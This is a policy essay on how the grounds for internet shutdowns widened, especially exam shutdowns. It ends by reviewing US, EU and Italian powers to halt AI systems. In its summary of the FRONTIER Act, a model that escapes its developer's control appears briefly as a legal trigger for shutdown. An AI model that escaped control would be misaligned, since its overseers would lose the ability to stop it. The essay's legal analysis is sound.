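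The 2019 count of 17 exam shutdowns worldwide also looks low, given that they were already routine in Iraq and Syria. If Iraq cut service on about as many mornings in 2019 as in 2023, the count must be too low.

But exam shutdowns are among the easiest to identify, because anyone can compare their dates with the exam timetable. An order for an Indian district that cites only "public safety" is much more likely to end up under "government action". If so, better labelling would have added more to the figures for protests and communal violence than to those for exams. Counting how many of the 119 events in 2019 fell on exam days would be one way to test this, but the audit report does not give that number.

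Some of the increase is probably real, because Kreitem reports a significant rise in Syria between 2023 and 2024, when labelling is unlikely to have changed much. But the fivefold figure is too uncertain to measure how far the grounds widened.

The fall in 2025, from 85 to 59, is easier to explain, at least in part. Kreitem's percentages imply about 25 exam shutdowns in Syria in 2024, and Access Now found 11 the following year, after the change of government. That difference would account for about half of the fall, although the two Syrian figures come from different organisations. Algeria's move to blocking apps and the apparent absence of Indian exam shutdowns may account for much of the rest. Iraq's count seems to have risen slightly, from 46 to 52.

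### Stated reasons and observed reasons

Pulse records a single cause for each event, so it can't be used to compare what a government said with what observers believed. Access Now's researchers record the official justification and their own view of the cause in separate columns.

*Targeted, cut off, and left in the dark*, Taye's report for Access Now on shutdowns in 2019, compares governments' justifications with the causes that observers identified. Governments acknowledged 116 of that year's 213 shutdowns. They justified 33 as a way to fight fake news, hate speech or content promoting violence, 30 as precautionary measures, 24 as public safety, 14 as national security and three as protection for school exams. The remaining 12 had other reasons or none that the researchers could establish. Observers most often identified protests, military action (mostly in India) and communal violence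 as the causes. Taye concludes that the official justifications "rarely match" the actual causes, and suggests that "public safety" could mean that a government expected protests.

The figures don't quite support such a strong conclusion. A protest is an occasion for a shutdown, whereas public safety is a purpose. If officials cut the internet during a march because they sincerely feared a riot, the shutdown would appear under "public safety" in one column and "protests" in the other, even though the officials had told the truth. "Precautionary measures" barely states a reason. The researchers who judge the causes work for an organisation that opposes every shutdown. That doesn't make them wrong, but an independent check would be desirable. Much of the mismatch therefore shows that officials chose vague words, and each case has to be examined separately to decide whether they used a pretext.

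Some individual cases are more persuasive than the totals. Chad's government blocked social media for 472 days in 2018 and 2019, citing security. New Atlas' *How governments shut the internet down to suppress dissent* notes that the block began as parliament was recommending a constitutional change that would let President Idriss Déby stay in office until 2033. The evidence of an unstated motive is weaker for Bangladesh, which cited national security when it cut mobile service along its border with India on 31 December 2019. Taye reports only speculation by observers that the government wanted to discourage people from fleeing the police response to protests in India.

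Rosson and Anthonio make a similar comparison for 2025. When governments acknowledged shutdowns during protests, they cited national security or public safety, but most of these shutdowns coincided with protests against the government or by opposition parties. This is some reason to suspect that the stated grounds were a pretext, though it doesn't prove that they were.

Governments are usually more candid about exam shutdowns than about any other kind. Both of Access Now's columns have a category for exams, and in most cases the ministry and the observers would both choose it, though West Bengal's 2022 order was an exception. Counting mismatches between the columns to find mission creep would therefore miss most exam shutdowns.

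### Older grounds did not disappear

Neither dataset can show when governments first gave exams as a reason for shutdowns, because Iraq and Syria had done so before either dataset begins. Access Now already listed preventing cheating among the common official justifications in its report on 2018, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now report reveals extent of internet shutdowns* (2019). The counts are more useful for checking whether governments stopped using shutdowns for graver reasons as they began using them for lesser ones.

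Access Now attributed 65 shutdowns to protests in 2019 and 64 in 2025, and 12 to elections in each of those years. The figures are not fully comparable, because the 2025 protest figure includes political instability, and Access Now's *#KeepItOn* describes changes to the method in 2024 and additions to the records of earlier years. Still, they do not suggest that protest shutdowns were dying out. Conflict was the leading trigger for the third year running in 2025, and its total of 125 was the highest Access Now had ever recorded.

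The Internet Society counted 49 protest shutdowns in 2019 and 23 in 2024. Better labelling can't easily explain the decline, since it should have raised the later number. The two organisations therefore disagree about whether protest shutdowns have become less common, but both still record some every year.

Exam shutdowns also continued after their numbers fell. In October 2026, Access Now's *#NoExamShutdown* (2026) described governments across the Middle East and North Africa as still imposing them.

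The counts support the modest claim that governments added new grounds and kept the old ones. Sometimes both appear in the same country in a single year. Taye counts at least eight shutdowns in Iraq in 2019, some for school exams and others during violent protests.

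## Why the grounds for a shutdown widen, and when they narrow

Governments added exams to their reasons for shutdowns and kept the older reasons, but the shutdown counts don't show why. Six causes are plausible: legal terms that can be stretched to cover new cases, a first shutdown that makes the next one easier, agencies that request shutdowns but don't suffer the resulting harm, officials who fear blame for an exam leak more than for an outage, the lack of any duty to show that a shutdown worked, and imitation of neighbours. Legal scholars had described several of these in general terms long before the first exam shutdown.

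### Slippery slopes and function creep

People make a slippery slope argument when they oppose an acceptable decision because they think it will lead to a bad one. In *Slippery Slopes* (1985), the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer called the decision at hand the instant case and the feared one the danger case. For shutdowns, the instant case might be an insurgency and the danger case a school exam. The argument works only if the first decision makes the second more likely, though it need not make it inevitable (Rizzo and Whitman, *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, 2003). The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, quotes Schauer's warning that such claims "deserve to be viewed skeptically" and gives taxation as an example. The US government could in theory tax all income at 100%, but it has no incentive to, so there is no slope.

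Eugene Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) sorts the ways this can happen into types. Volokh, a law professor, defines a slippery slope as any situation where decision A materially raises the chance that other people will make decision B, even if the two are easy to tell apart. An insurgency obviously differs from an exam, but the next minister may still shut down the internet for both. Volokh wrote about voters, legislators and judges, and says he did not look closely at executive decisions. Almost all shutdowns are executive decisions, which a few officials can make in an afternoon, so his types need some adapting.

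Writers on surveillance and databases use a related term, function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore disputable change in what a data-processing system is properly for. The system's use changes in kind but seems to change only in degree, so nobody debates it. Koops says this separates function creep from innovation.

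The definition fits Indian shutdown orders fairly well, although a legal power is not a data-processing system. Rajasthan's orders of 2021 called exam cheating a threat to public safety, so on paper a shutdown for an exam appeared to serve the power's existing purpose. The definition fits Iraq badly, because a national shutdown that the government announces in advance is not imperceptible. An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objects that definitions like Koops's treat function creep as an exception, when being easy to repurpose is a core feature of algorithmic systems. Shutdowns are also easy to repurpose, because an operator's engineers do the same thing for an exam as for a riot. But that doesn't explain why only some governments repurpose them.

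### Elastic legal words

Officials who want a shutdown cite an undefined phrase in an existing statute, such as "public safety", to cover a smaller danger than before. Even a law meant to protect internet access can contain such words. Sudan's constitution of 2019 gave citizens a right to use the internet "without prejudice to public order, safety, and morals", and exam shutdowns began there the next year. Cupler considers the shutdowns a breach of the constitution, but the exception is broad enough for the government to defend them easily.

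Of the slippery slopes Volokh describes, the closest to the widening of shutdowns is the legal effect slippery slope, in which a court justifies one decision in terms vague enough to cover another. He explains that a vague rule can shift without anyone intending it, because judges have a range of decisions that most observers would accept as reasonable, and each ruling near the edge extends that range a little for the next judge. Officials who sign shutdown orders are under less pressure than judges to explain how a new case resembles the old ones, so they can go further in one step, as in Gujarat, where the grounds for shutdowns went from statewide riots to a recruitment exam in six months.

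Vague wording in a law is not enough to widen the grounds for shutdowns. Kerala had the same law as Rajasthan but reported no shutdowns under the 2017 rules. This is Schauer's point about incentives, that somebody has to want the shutdown. Vague wording is not always necessary either. The Jordan Open Source Association, a digital rights group that Cupler cites, says that no law allowed Jordan's education ministry to ask the telecom regulator to block sites, and that the decision belonged to a judge or public prosecutor. The regulator blocked messaging apps anyway. Vague wording probably matters most where officials expect someone to check the order against the statute.

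### A first use that makes the next one cheap

The first shutdown leaves behind equipment, experienced staff and a procedure that operators have already followed. Officials can then cut service for a purpose that would not have justified the effort of setting these up. Volokh calls this a cost-lowering slippery slope and illustrates it with street cameras.

Suppose that 20% of voters oppose the cameras altogether, 20% want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60% want cameras with both. Suppose also that 30% of each of the last two groups think any cameras cost too much. A proposal for the full system gets only 42% of the vote. Basic cameras get 56%, because people who want the full system support them too. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection to cost disappears, and the full system gets 60%. The people who wanted only basic cameras have helped bring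 about the outcome they liked least, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

Similarly, an education ministry could have long wanted to cut the internet on exam mornings but been unable to persuade a cabinet to develop the means. Iraq's dates fit this explanation well, since its first exam shutdown came a year after the government cut service over ISIS, but Algeria seems to have disrupted the internet for exams before it did so for politics. An earlier shutdown may also save little technical work, since an operator can withdraw its routes by changing a configuration. It probably saves more administrative work, because officials learn who has to sign and whether the operators will comply.

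Two more of Volokh's types fit parts of the record. In an enforcement need slope, some people who would prefer no ban would still rather see an existing ban strictly enforced than flouted. Jharkhand cut mobile internet for an exam in 2024, then cut fixed-line internet too the next day. In Kashmir, officials banned unauthorised VPNs, which people were using to get around blocks. This type explains why a measure becomes harsher, but not why officials start using it for a new purpose.

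Volokh also describes small change tolerance, in which people with limited time for politics ignore steps that seem too minor to fight over, and journalists lose interest by the sixth or seventh step of a series. Exams are a much less serious reason for a shutdown than riots, but losing mobile data for four hours is also much less of a burden than losing it for a week. Gujarat's exam shutdown may have met little resistance because the burden was small.

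His attitude-altering slope, in which people take a rule's existence as evidence that it is right and become more willing to accept its extension, has less support. Assam cut the internet during violent protests in 2019, but when it did so for exams in 2022, Scroll reported widespread resentment and a resident went to court over the shutdowns. The earlier shutdown had evidently not persuaded these people that the later ones were right.

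### Who asks, who pays and who gets the blame

An education ministry that requests a shutdown gets whatever protection it gives the exam, while most of the harm falls on other people. The ministry therefore has little reason to ask for a shorter or smaller shutdown. The founder of a Sudanese app that connects patients with hospitals said that most ambulance requests came in the morning, when the exam shutdowns took place. Cupler reports that patients had to telephone instead and waited longer, and that the company lost 20% of its customers because they could not get through. In Jordan in 2021, workers at vaccination centres could not open registration data, and large crowds formed.

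The best evidence for this explanation comes from Iraq. In 2023 the communications ministry, which reportedly owes internet companies up to $4 million in compensation for shutdowns, refused to carry them out, although the education ministry kept asking for them. One refusal is not much evidence, though, and the minister may have had other reasons.

Algeria is a partial counterexample, because the telecommunications and education ministers made the 2016 decision together. The largest internet provider there is state-owned, so the state bore some of the loss. A ministry that shares the loss may still agree to a shutdown if it expects an exam leak to be worse.

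Fear of blame adds to the same pressure. People blame the education minister for a leak, but no one official is obviously responsible when an outage ruins a morning's trade. Ministers who doubt that shutdowns work may therefore still request them to protect themselves from blame. Algeria's president said in 2020 that a country moving towards e-commerce and electronic payment needed strong internet service, yet the authorities cut it again for the 2021 exams. Perhaps the officials in charge of the exams feared a leak more than the president's displeasure. But he may also not have pressed the matter, and officials rarely admit to acting out of fear of blame.

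Ministers in countries that have never shut down the internet for exams face the same risk of embarrassment if exam questions leak. Fear of blame can therefore explain a shutdown only where cutting the internet is already a realistic option.

None of Volokh's types of slippery slope closely fits these two causes. The nearest is the political power slope, in which a new programme creates beneficiaries and staff who push for it to grow, but education ministries existed before shutdowns and did not need them to gain influence. Strictly speaking, neither cause is a slippery slope, because both would push a ministry towards an exam shutdown even if the government had never cut the internet before.

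### No duty to show that it worked

If nobody has to evaluate a shutdown, officials can find a reason to repeat it whatever happens. They can credit the shutdown when no exam questions leak, and argue for stricter measures if some do. In 2021, Sudan's authorities were cutting the internet for three hours a day, but questions from the Islamic Studies exam leaked anyway and the exam had to be postponed. The authorities still ordered shutdowns for later exams.

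This resembles Volokh's erroneous evaluation slope, in which people see a good result after a policy and wrongly assume the policy caused it. He says this mistake is likely when something else may have produced the improvement, when the benefits are easier to see than the costs, or when the people who judge the policy are the ones who backed it. All three apply to exam shutdowns. Ministries often guard exam papers more closely at the same time, a secure exam is more visible than thousands of small losses, and the ministry that asked for the shutdown usually announces how the exam went.

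The lack of evaluation better explains why shutdowns continue than why they spread to new purposes. It can help them spread if officials mistake an exam that passes without incident for proof that the shutdown worked, and recommend the method to others. Volokh advises people who oppose extending a policy to bargain for a sound evaluation while the original policy is still under debate, because they have more leverage then. India's 2024 rules direct officials to consider other means before a shutdown, but don't require them to measure the result afterwards.

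### Imitation of neighbours

A government may see a neighbour cut the internet and decide to try it too. Mitchell reports a test of this by Conexion Segura y Libre's VEsinFiltro team, which used the Internet Society's Pulse records for 2019 to 2025. Among countries with no previously recorded shutdown, the probability of a first shutdown was 9.5% if at least one country across a land border had an active shutdown in the previous year, and about 1.0% if none did. The unrounded probabilities differ by a factor of 9.14.

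This large difference doesn't prove that countries influence each other. Neighbouring countries often share wars, refugee crises and waves of protest, and are more likely than distant ones to have similar political systems. Either could lead two governments to order shutdowns in consecutive years without the second copying the first. Monitoring groups may also watch a region more closely after one country there has cut service, and notice short shutdowns they would otherwise miss. Mitchell says the patterns do not establish causation, and mentions both influence between countries and shared security and political trends.

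The test also provides little evidence about grounds. It covers shutdowns for every reason, so a country that cut service over an exam could appear to follow a neighbour that had cut it over a coup. The Pulse records also start in 2019, so they exclude the years in which exam shutdowns began. Better evidence of imitation would be a new adopter that used its neighbour's stated ground, hours or wording, or an official who named the neighbour as a model.

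Exam shutdowns cluster geographically. They make up 81.1% of the shutdowns that Pulse recorded in the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan, though Pulse counts each morning's shutdown separately. According to Cupler, the neighboring countries of Iraq, Syria and Jordan all began restricting the internet for exams in 2015. They may have copied one another, or they may have been reacting to the same problem.

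The clearest statement about imitation comes from India, where Assam's chief minister claimed that Jharkhand had learnt from his state's exam shutdowns. He was not a neutral witness. But the two states do not share a border, so if he was right, governments copy those they hear about, and a shared border is only a rough guide to which ones those are. Volokh's attitude-altering slope partly explains such imitation. He quotes an American court that treated other jurisdictions' laws as evidence of sound policy, and a ministry could view another government's exam shutdowns the same way.

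### A new problem or an old power

All six causes are compatible with the idea that exam shutdowns grew out of earlier security shutdowns. A rival explanation is that exam shutdowns had little to do with the earlier ones. In this account, cheap smartphones and messaging apps created a new problem for education ministries by letting a single photograph of an exam paper reach a whole country in minutes, and the ministries chose the most obvious way to stop it.

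The Algerian case supports this account. Cupler writes that half a million students had to retake the baccalaureate in 2016 because questions had leaked, and that this led to the first full shutdown. The government had bought jammers, surveillance cameras and metal detectors for exam halls, but the education minister argued that they were not enough because material could leak online so quickly. Cupler also writes that the authorities had been blocking social media at exam time before 2016, so the leak may have made an existing practice harsher. Other sources date both the blocks and the full shutdowns later. In every version, the government was responding to leaks, and it had no known earlier security shutdown to extend.

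The dates elsewhere also favour the rival account. Exam shutdowns started in Iraq, Syria and Jordan in 2015, and in Algeria and Gujarat in 2016. Syria's first security shutdown came four years before its first exam shutdown, Iraq's one year before, and Gujarat's six months before. If exam shutdowns had grown mainly out of security shutdowns, they would probably have begun at more scattered times. Something that reached all these places at about the same time, such as messaging apps, better explains the timing.

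It explains less well which governments chose shutdowns. Smartphones spread almost everywhere, and many countries have exams that decide who goes to university, but most of those countries protect the papers without disrupting the internet. Leaks created demand for a response, but whether a government cut off the internet probably depended more on its control over the networks and on whether its officials already saw shutdowns as normal.

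The two accounts lead to different advice. If security shutdowns made later ones easier to impose, strict limits on the first use would have prevented many of them. If exam leaks were the main cause, such limits would have done less, and secure exams are the better remedy. On either account, an Indian official who uses emergency powers to protect a recruitment test has widened the grounds for a shutdown, though the motive is more sympathetic if leaks were the main cause.

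Researchers could test the two accounts by comparing Indian states that had suffered similar exam leaks, since Indian states share a telecom law and acquired smartphones at roughly the same time. If earlier use matters, states that had already cut the internet over riots should have turned to exam shutdowns sooner and more often, but that history should make little difference if only leaks matter.

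The paperwork for each state's first exam shutdown would also help show whether the existing power or the new problem led to it. An order that reused the text of a riot order, on the advice of the same police officers, would suggest that officials were extending a power they already used. If the education department instead drew up a new plan after a leak, that would suggest they were responding to the new problem. Some of these orders, such as Gujarat's, were issued before the Supreme Court told governments in 2020 to publish them, and governments have not always published later ones. Researchers might therefore have to request the orders or find them in court files.

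Later events could also provide evidence if a country secures its exams and stops cutting the internet for them. Under the rival account, officials should then cut it only in a serious emergency. If they start cutting it for some other minor purpose, the habit has continued after the original problem was solved. Syria is worth watching because it seems to have held its 2026 exams without a shutdown.

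### When the grounds narrow

Most of the known reductions eased the restrictions but kept exams as a ground for imposing them. Algeria moved from full shutdowns to blocking apps, Jordan confined its blocks to a few masts, and Iraq shortened its shutdowns. Only a few governments stopped treating exams as a reason to cut the internet. Syria seems to have done so in 2026, Indian states did in 2025 if the records are complete, and Iraq did for its primary schools in 2024.

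Business losses came before Algeria's change but took a long time to have any effect. Cupler cites an estimate that the exam shutdown of September 2020 cost Algeria nearly $388 million. The shutdown lasted 52.5 hours, from 7:30 to 18:00 on five days. Algerian experts have estimated losses of 500 million dinars an hour, which would make the total only about half as large at the exchange rate of the time, so the true figure is uncertain. Either amount would be a serious loss, yet Algeria was still disrupting connections during exams in 2024. The main sign that these losses influenced the government is the education minister's later condition that alternatives must not harm businesses.

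Volokh's political power slope can also lead to fewer restrictions, and it may do so here. He notes that a policy becomes easier or harder to change as the number of people it personally affects grows or shrinks. As more people sell goods, receive wages and see doctors online, each shutdown harms more of them, and a government that ignored their complaints in 2016 may find them harder to ignore ten years later.

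A dispute between ministries had a faster but weaker effect. Iraq's communications ministry refused to shut down the internet in 2023, but the government overruled it within weeks. The ministry could delay a shutdown but not veto it. In 2026 its new minister, Mustafa Sanad, seems to have had more success by offering the education ministry an alternative to shutdowns. According to 964media, he said he had promised to develop one at the time of parliament's vote on his appointment, days before the cabinet approved that year's shutdowns. The shutdowns fell from 90 minutes in the exam series that ended on 14 July to 50 in the next (Internet Society, 2026). Sanad's system was not yet in use, so it can't have caused the reduction directly. His promise may have made it easier to agree to shorter shutdowns, but the available accounts give no official reason for the change.

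Technical substitutes for shutdowns have a mixed record. In 2016 Jordan's education ministry installed expensive jammers in exam halls but never used them. The jammers needed specialists to switch them on and posed a risk to people with some heart conditions. Syria kept cutting the internet for years after it adopted encrypted exam papers, but in 2026 the authorities relied on a substitute instead. The difference may be political. The ministers who took office after Assad's fall had inherited the shutdowns, so they could drop them without admitting that their own policy had failed. Volokh observes that a policy's backers want their favourable predictions confirmed, and a new government has fewer such predictions to defend. But Syria's new government also shut down the internet in its first exam season, so the change of government was not enough by itself.

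Courts narrowed shutdowns when judges acted while the order was still in force, as in Jharkhand and Calcutta. Rajasthan's concession in court had no such effect because nobody enforced it. Volokh argues that a constitutional right can make people more willing to grant a limited power, since they can trust the courts to block its extension. Courts can block a four-hour shutdown only if a judge can hear the case that morning.

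Some reductions in shutdowns followed campaigners' appeals, but many shutdowns went ahead despite them. The Record's *School exams are no reason to block internet access* describes an open letter in which digital rights groups asked Iraq's leaders to keep the internet on for the exams in May and June. Such appeals have not ended the practice, as the Iraqi authorities cut service for exams in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Public pressure may have contributed to Algeria's change, as Access Now suggests, but businesses were also complaining at the time.

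In Volokh's camera example, voters who objected to the cost no longer have a reason to remove the cameras, because the city has already spent the money. Each exam shutdown, however, causes new losses, so a government always has something to gain by stopping. But the agency that asks for the shutdown doesn't get the savings. Iraq could test how much this matters by making the education ministry pay the compensation the government owes internet companies. If the ministry then asked for fewer or shorter shutdowns, that would suggest that a major reason they continue is that the ministry doesn't pay for them.

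## Legal powers to disable AI systems and the grounds used so far

Most legislation written specifically for disabling AI systems is still at the bill stage, and the laws that have passed are recent, so officials have had little chance to apply them more broadly than intended. But governments have blocked or limited AI services several times since 2023 under older laws on privacy, online content and government purchasing.

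American politicians use "kill switch" for several different measures. One requires developers to be able to shut down their own systems. Another lets an official block the release of a new model. A third, the power to stop a running system, is closest to an internet shutdown because it interrupts a service that people already depend on.

### Duties to be able to shut down

California's legislature passed an early version of the duty, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the means to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to stop their customers' models. Developers would also have had to consider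 whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill would have let the attorney general sue a developer that broke the law and ask for an injunction. A judge, not state officials, would have decided whether to order a shutdown.

The duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The same threshold applied to crimes that a model carried out with little human oversight. The definition also covered other grave harms "of comparable severity", so it was not purely numerical. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their use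 was.

Several states then shifted their emphasis from liability to transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). California's next law, SB 53, has no shutdown requirement.

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). In October Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for technology, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). On 7 December California lawmakers introduced a package of bills that would ensure emergency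 shutdown plans for unsafe AI and temporarily ban self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

A duty of this kind gives officials no power, but it makes a later power easier to use. Once every large developer has a tested way to stop its models, an official who wants to stop one for a minor reason would not be asking for anything technically difficult. This is Volokh's cost-lowering slope, but it is a weak argument against the duty because a government facing a dangerous model would need the same way to stop it.

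### Powers to block a release

By early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. None is law, but each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under a licensing system like this, officials can keep a model off the market by withholding approval, without finding that there is an emergency, so the standard for approval matters more than any legal trigger.

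The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who first released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

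The SAFE draft would also let CAISI, a federal AI testing centre, enforce limits on how fast companies' models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban, in effect, fully automated AI research. Officials could thus restrict a company's research before it had a finished model to block.

Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senate negotiators were separately discussing a power to block unsafe models together with a duty of care for AI companies, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

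The executive branch has acted without a statute. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In December, Hashim and colleagues wrote that MONITOR's requirement for approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, a voluntary review became something close to a licence within about six months. That would give the executive branch a power similar to MONITOR's without legislation, and a company that depends on federal contracts and goodwill may be reluctant to test whether it can refuse. But a company may also cooperate because it wants the review, and the brief remark by Hashim and colleagues doesn't show that officials have prevented any release.

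Blocking a model's release is politically easier for officials than disabling a model already in use, because an outage angers users, while few people complain about missing a model they have never used. The developer will object, but it has an obvious financial interest in doing so.

### Powers to stop a running system

The EU AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, in the version that Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, contain detailed powers to stop systems already in use:

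| Power | Who decides | Finding required | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, AI systems | National market surveillance authority | Risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | No fixed end | National courts, and the European Commission if there is an objection |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Measure is "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed end | EU courts |
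| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Commerce Secretary | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days | Hearing in the department; courts only on certain constitutional claims |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | Commerce Secretary | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | 90 days, renewable | Federal district court in Washington, then an appeals court |

#### The EU AI Act

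The procedure in the EU AI Act comes from product safety rules. A national authority evaluates an AI system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. If it finds that the system breaks the Act, it tells the operator to fix, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline it sets, at most 15 working days away. The authority can restrict or withdraw the system only if the operator fails to act. Other member states and the Commission then normally have three months to object, and if any of them does, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. Authorities can also act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

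"Fundamental rights" include privacy and freedom from discrimination, among others, so a European authority could act against a biased hiring tool under the law as written. Such a broad ground leaves less room for widening, as defined here, because the legislature accepted less serious grounds from the start.

The Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model, which is trained for many kinds of task, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission may demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Act does not repeat this condition for withdrawal, although withdrawal is the harsher measure. A provider that ignores the Commission's request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

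#### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a long discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that only seven weeks passed between the draft and the bill, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced with four cosponsors from both parties. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes the bill as a national, risk-based framework. Trahan's later revision keeps a power to block dangerous models, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

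The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in this July version, lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition of catastrophic risk requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

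- gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

The July bill requires the billion dollars in losses to come from a "single incident", as the state laws do. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the earlier draft with state laws, notes that the draft lacked this condition. Under the draft, an official might have passed the billion-dollar threshold by adding up thousands of small frauds across the country.

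The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so a risk can be imminent even if the harm is years away. For example, if the Secretary believed that a model could help someone make a pathogen in two years' time, the Secretary could argue that the risk is already present.

The Secretary must consult an Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement. An order can come in two stages. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination, and the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait, but must explain why in writing. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from that request to decide. The Secretary must show the developer all the information behind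 the order and bears the burden of proof, although a hearing officer whom the Secretary chooses may preside.

A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. The order lapses after 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding on current facts. The Secretary must rescind the order once the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

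Several of these provisions address problems seen in internet shutdowns. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different, whereas India's home ministry reportedly signed six orders in seven days for one protest site in Delhi. The department can raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model but can't lower it, so it can't use regulation to extend the emergency power to smaller models. Orders can also be limited to particular users, uses or safeguards, which makes it easier to avoid a complete shutdown.

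Court review is weaker because, until there is a final order, judges can hear only claims that the emergency section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. A developer whose only objection is that the Secretary misjudged the danger could lose its service for up to 45 days before a judge considered the question. The restriction has a reasonable purpose, since an injunction in the first week could release a model that turns out to be dangerous. But it prevents judges from reviewing the Secretary's assessment early, while service is still off, which is when Indian courts did most to narrow the grounds for shutdowns.

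After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days. The order remains in force unless the court suspends it, and the court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The Secretary must publish final orders, with some redactions, but does not have to publish provisional ones. Congressional committees receive copies of both within three days.

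The bill would also bar federal officials, including the President, from using any other power to limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to this section. An official could still use a different law by citing a different ground, such as privacy. The clause does not bind state governments. Policy Gradients, which considers the bill unusually promising, explains that the bill would override new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, but does not list emergency powers to shut down models.

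#### Other proposals

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down an AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm", after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Read literally, this condition concerns what a system is able to do, so a capable model would meet it at all times. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the power more narrowly, as applying in certain emergency situations. Officials would have much less freedom to use the power if they had to prove an emergency rather than only a capability.

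The SAFE draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues criticise the delay because AI is advancing so quickly. The delay could also encourage officials to widen the emergency power, because the bill would initially give them few other ways to act on a model that was unsafe but not an emergency.

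The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. As introduced, it would bring large data centres under cybersecurity regulation and let a minister give regulated operators binding directions on national security grounds. The bill is aimed at threats to networks, and none of its conditions for intervening concern what an AI model can do. But a minister who wanted to stop a model might find it easier to direct the data centre that runs it than to direct its developer.

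### Italy's use of privacy law

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI then cut off access to ChatGPT there. The Garante said OpenAI had not properly informed people whose data it collected, appeared to have no legal basis for using so much personal data in training, and did not check users' ages. It also said ChatGPT gave false information about real people.

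The legal basis was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets national authorities restrict data processing or ban it completely, either temporarily or permanently. A company can challenge such an order in court. In April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

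The Italian order was an ordinary use of privacy law, although some Italian politicians thought it disproportionate and losing a popular service for four weeks was a real drawback. The regulator cited breaches of the rules it exists to enforce, told the company how to correct them and lifted the restriction once the company had made the main changes. Applying an old law to a new technology does not widen the law's grounds if the purpose stays the same. The regulator had already used the same power in February 2023 against Replika, a companion chatbot, because of risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people.

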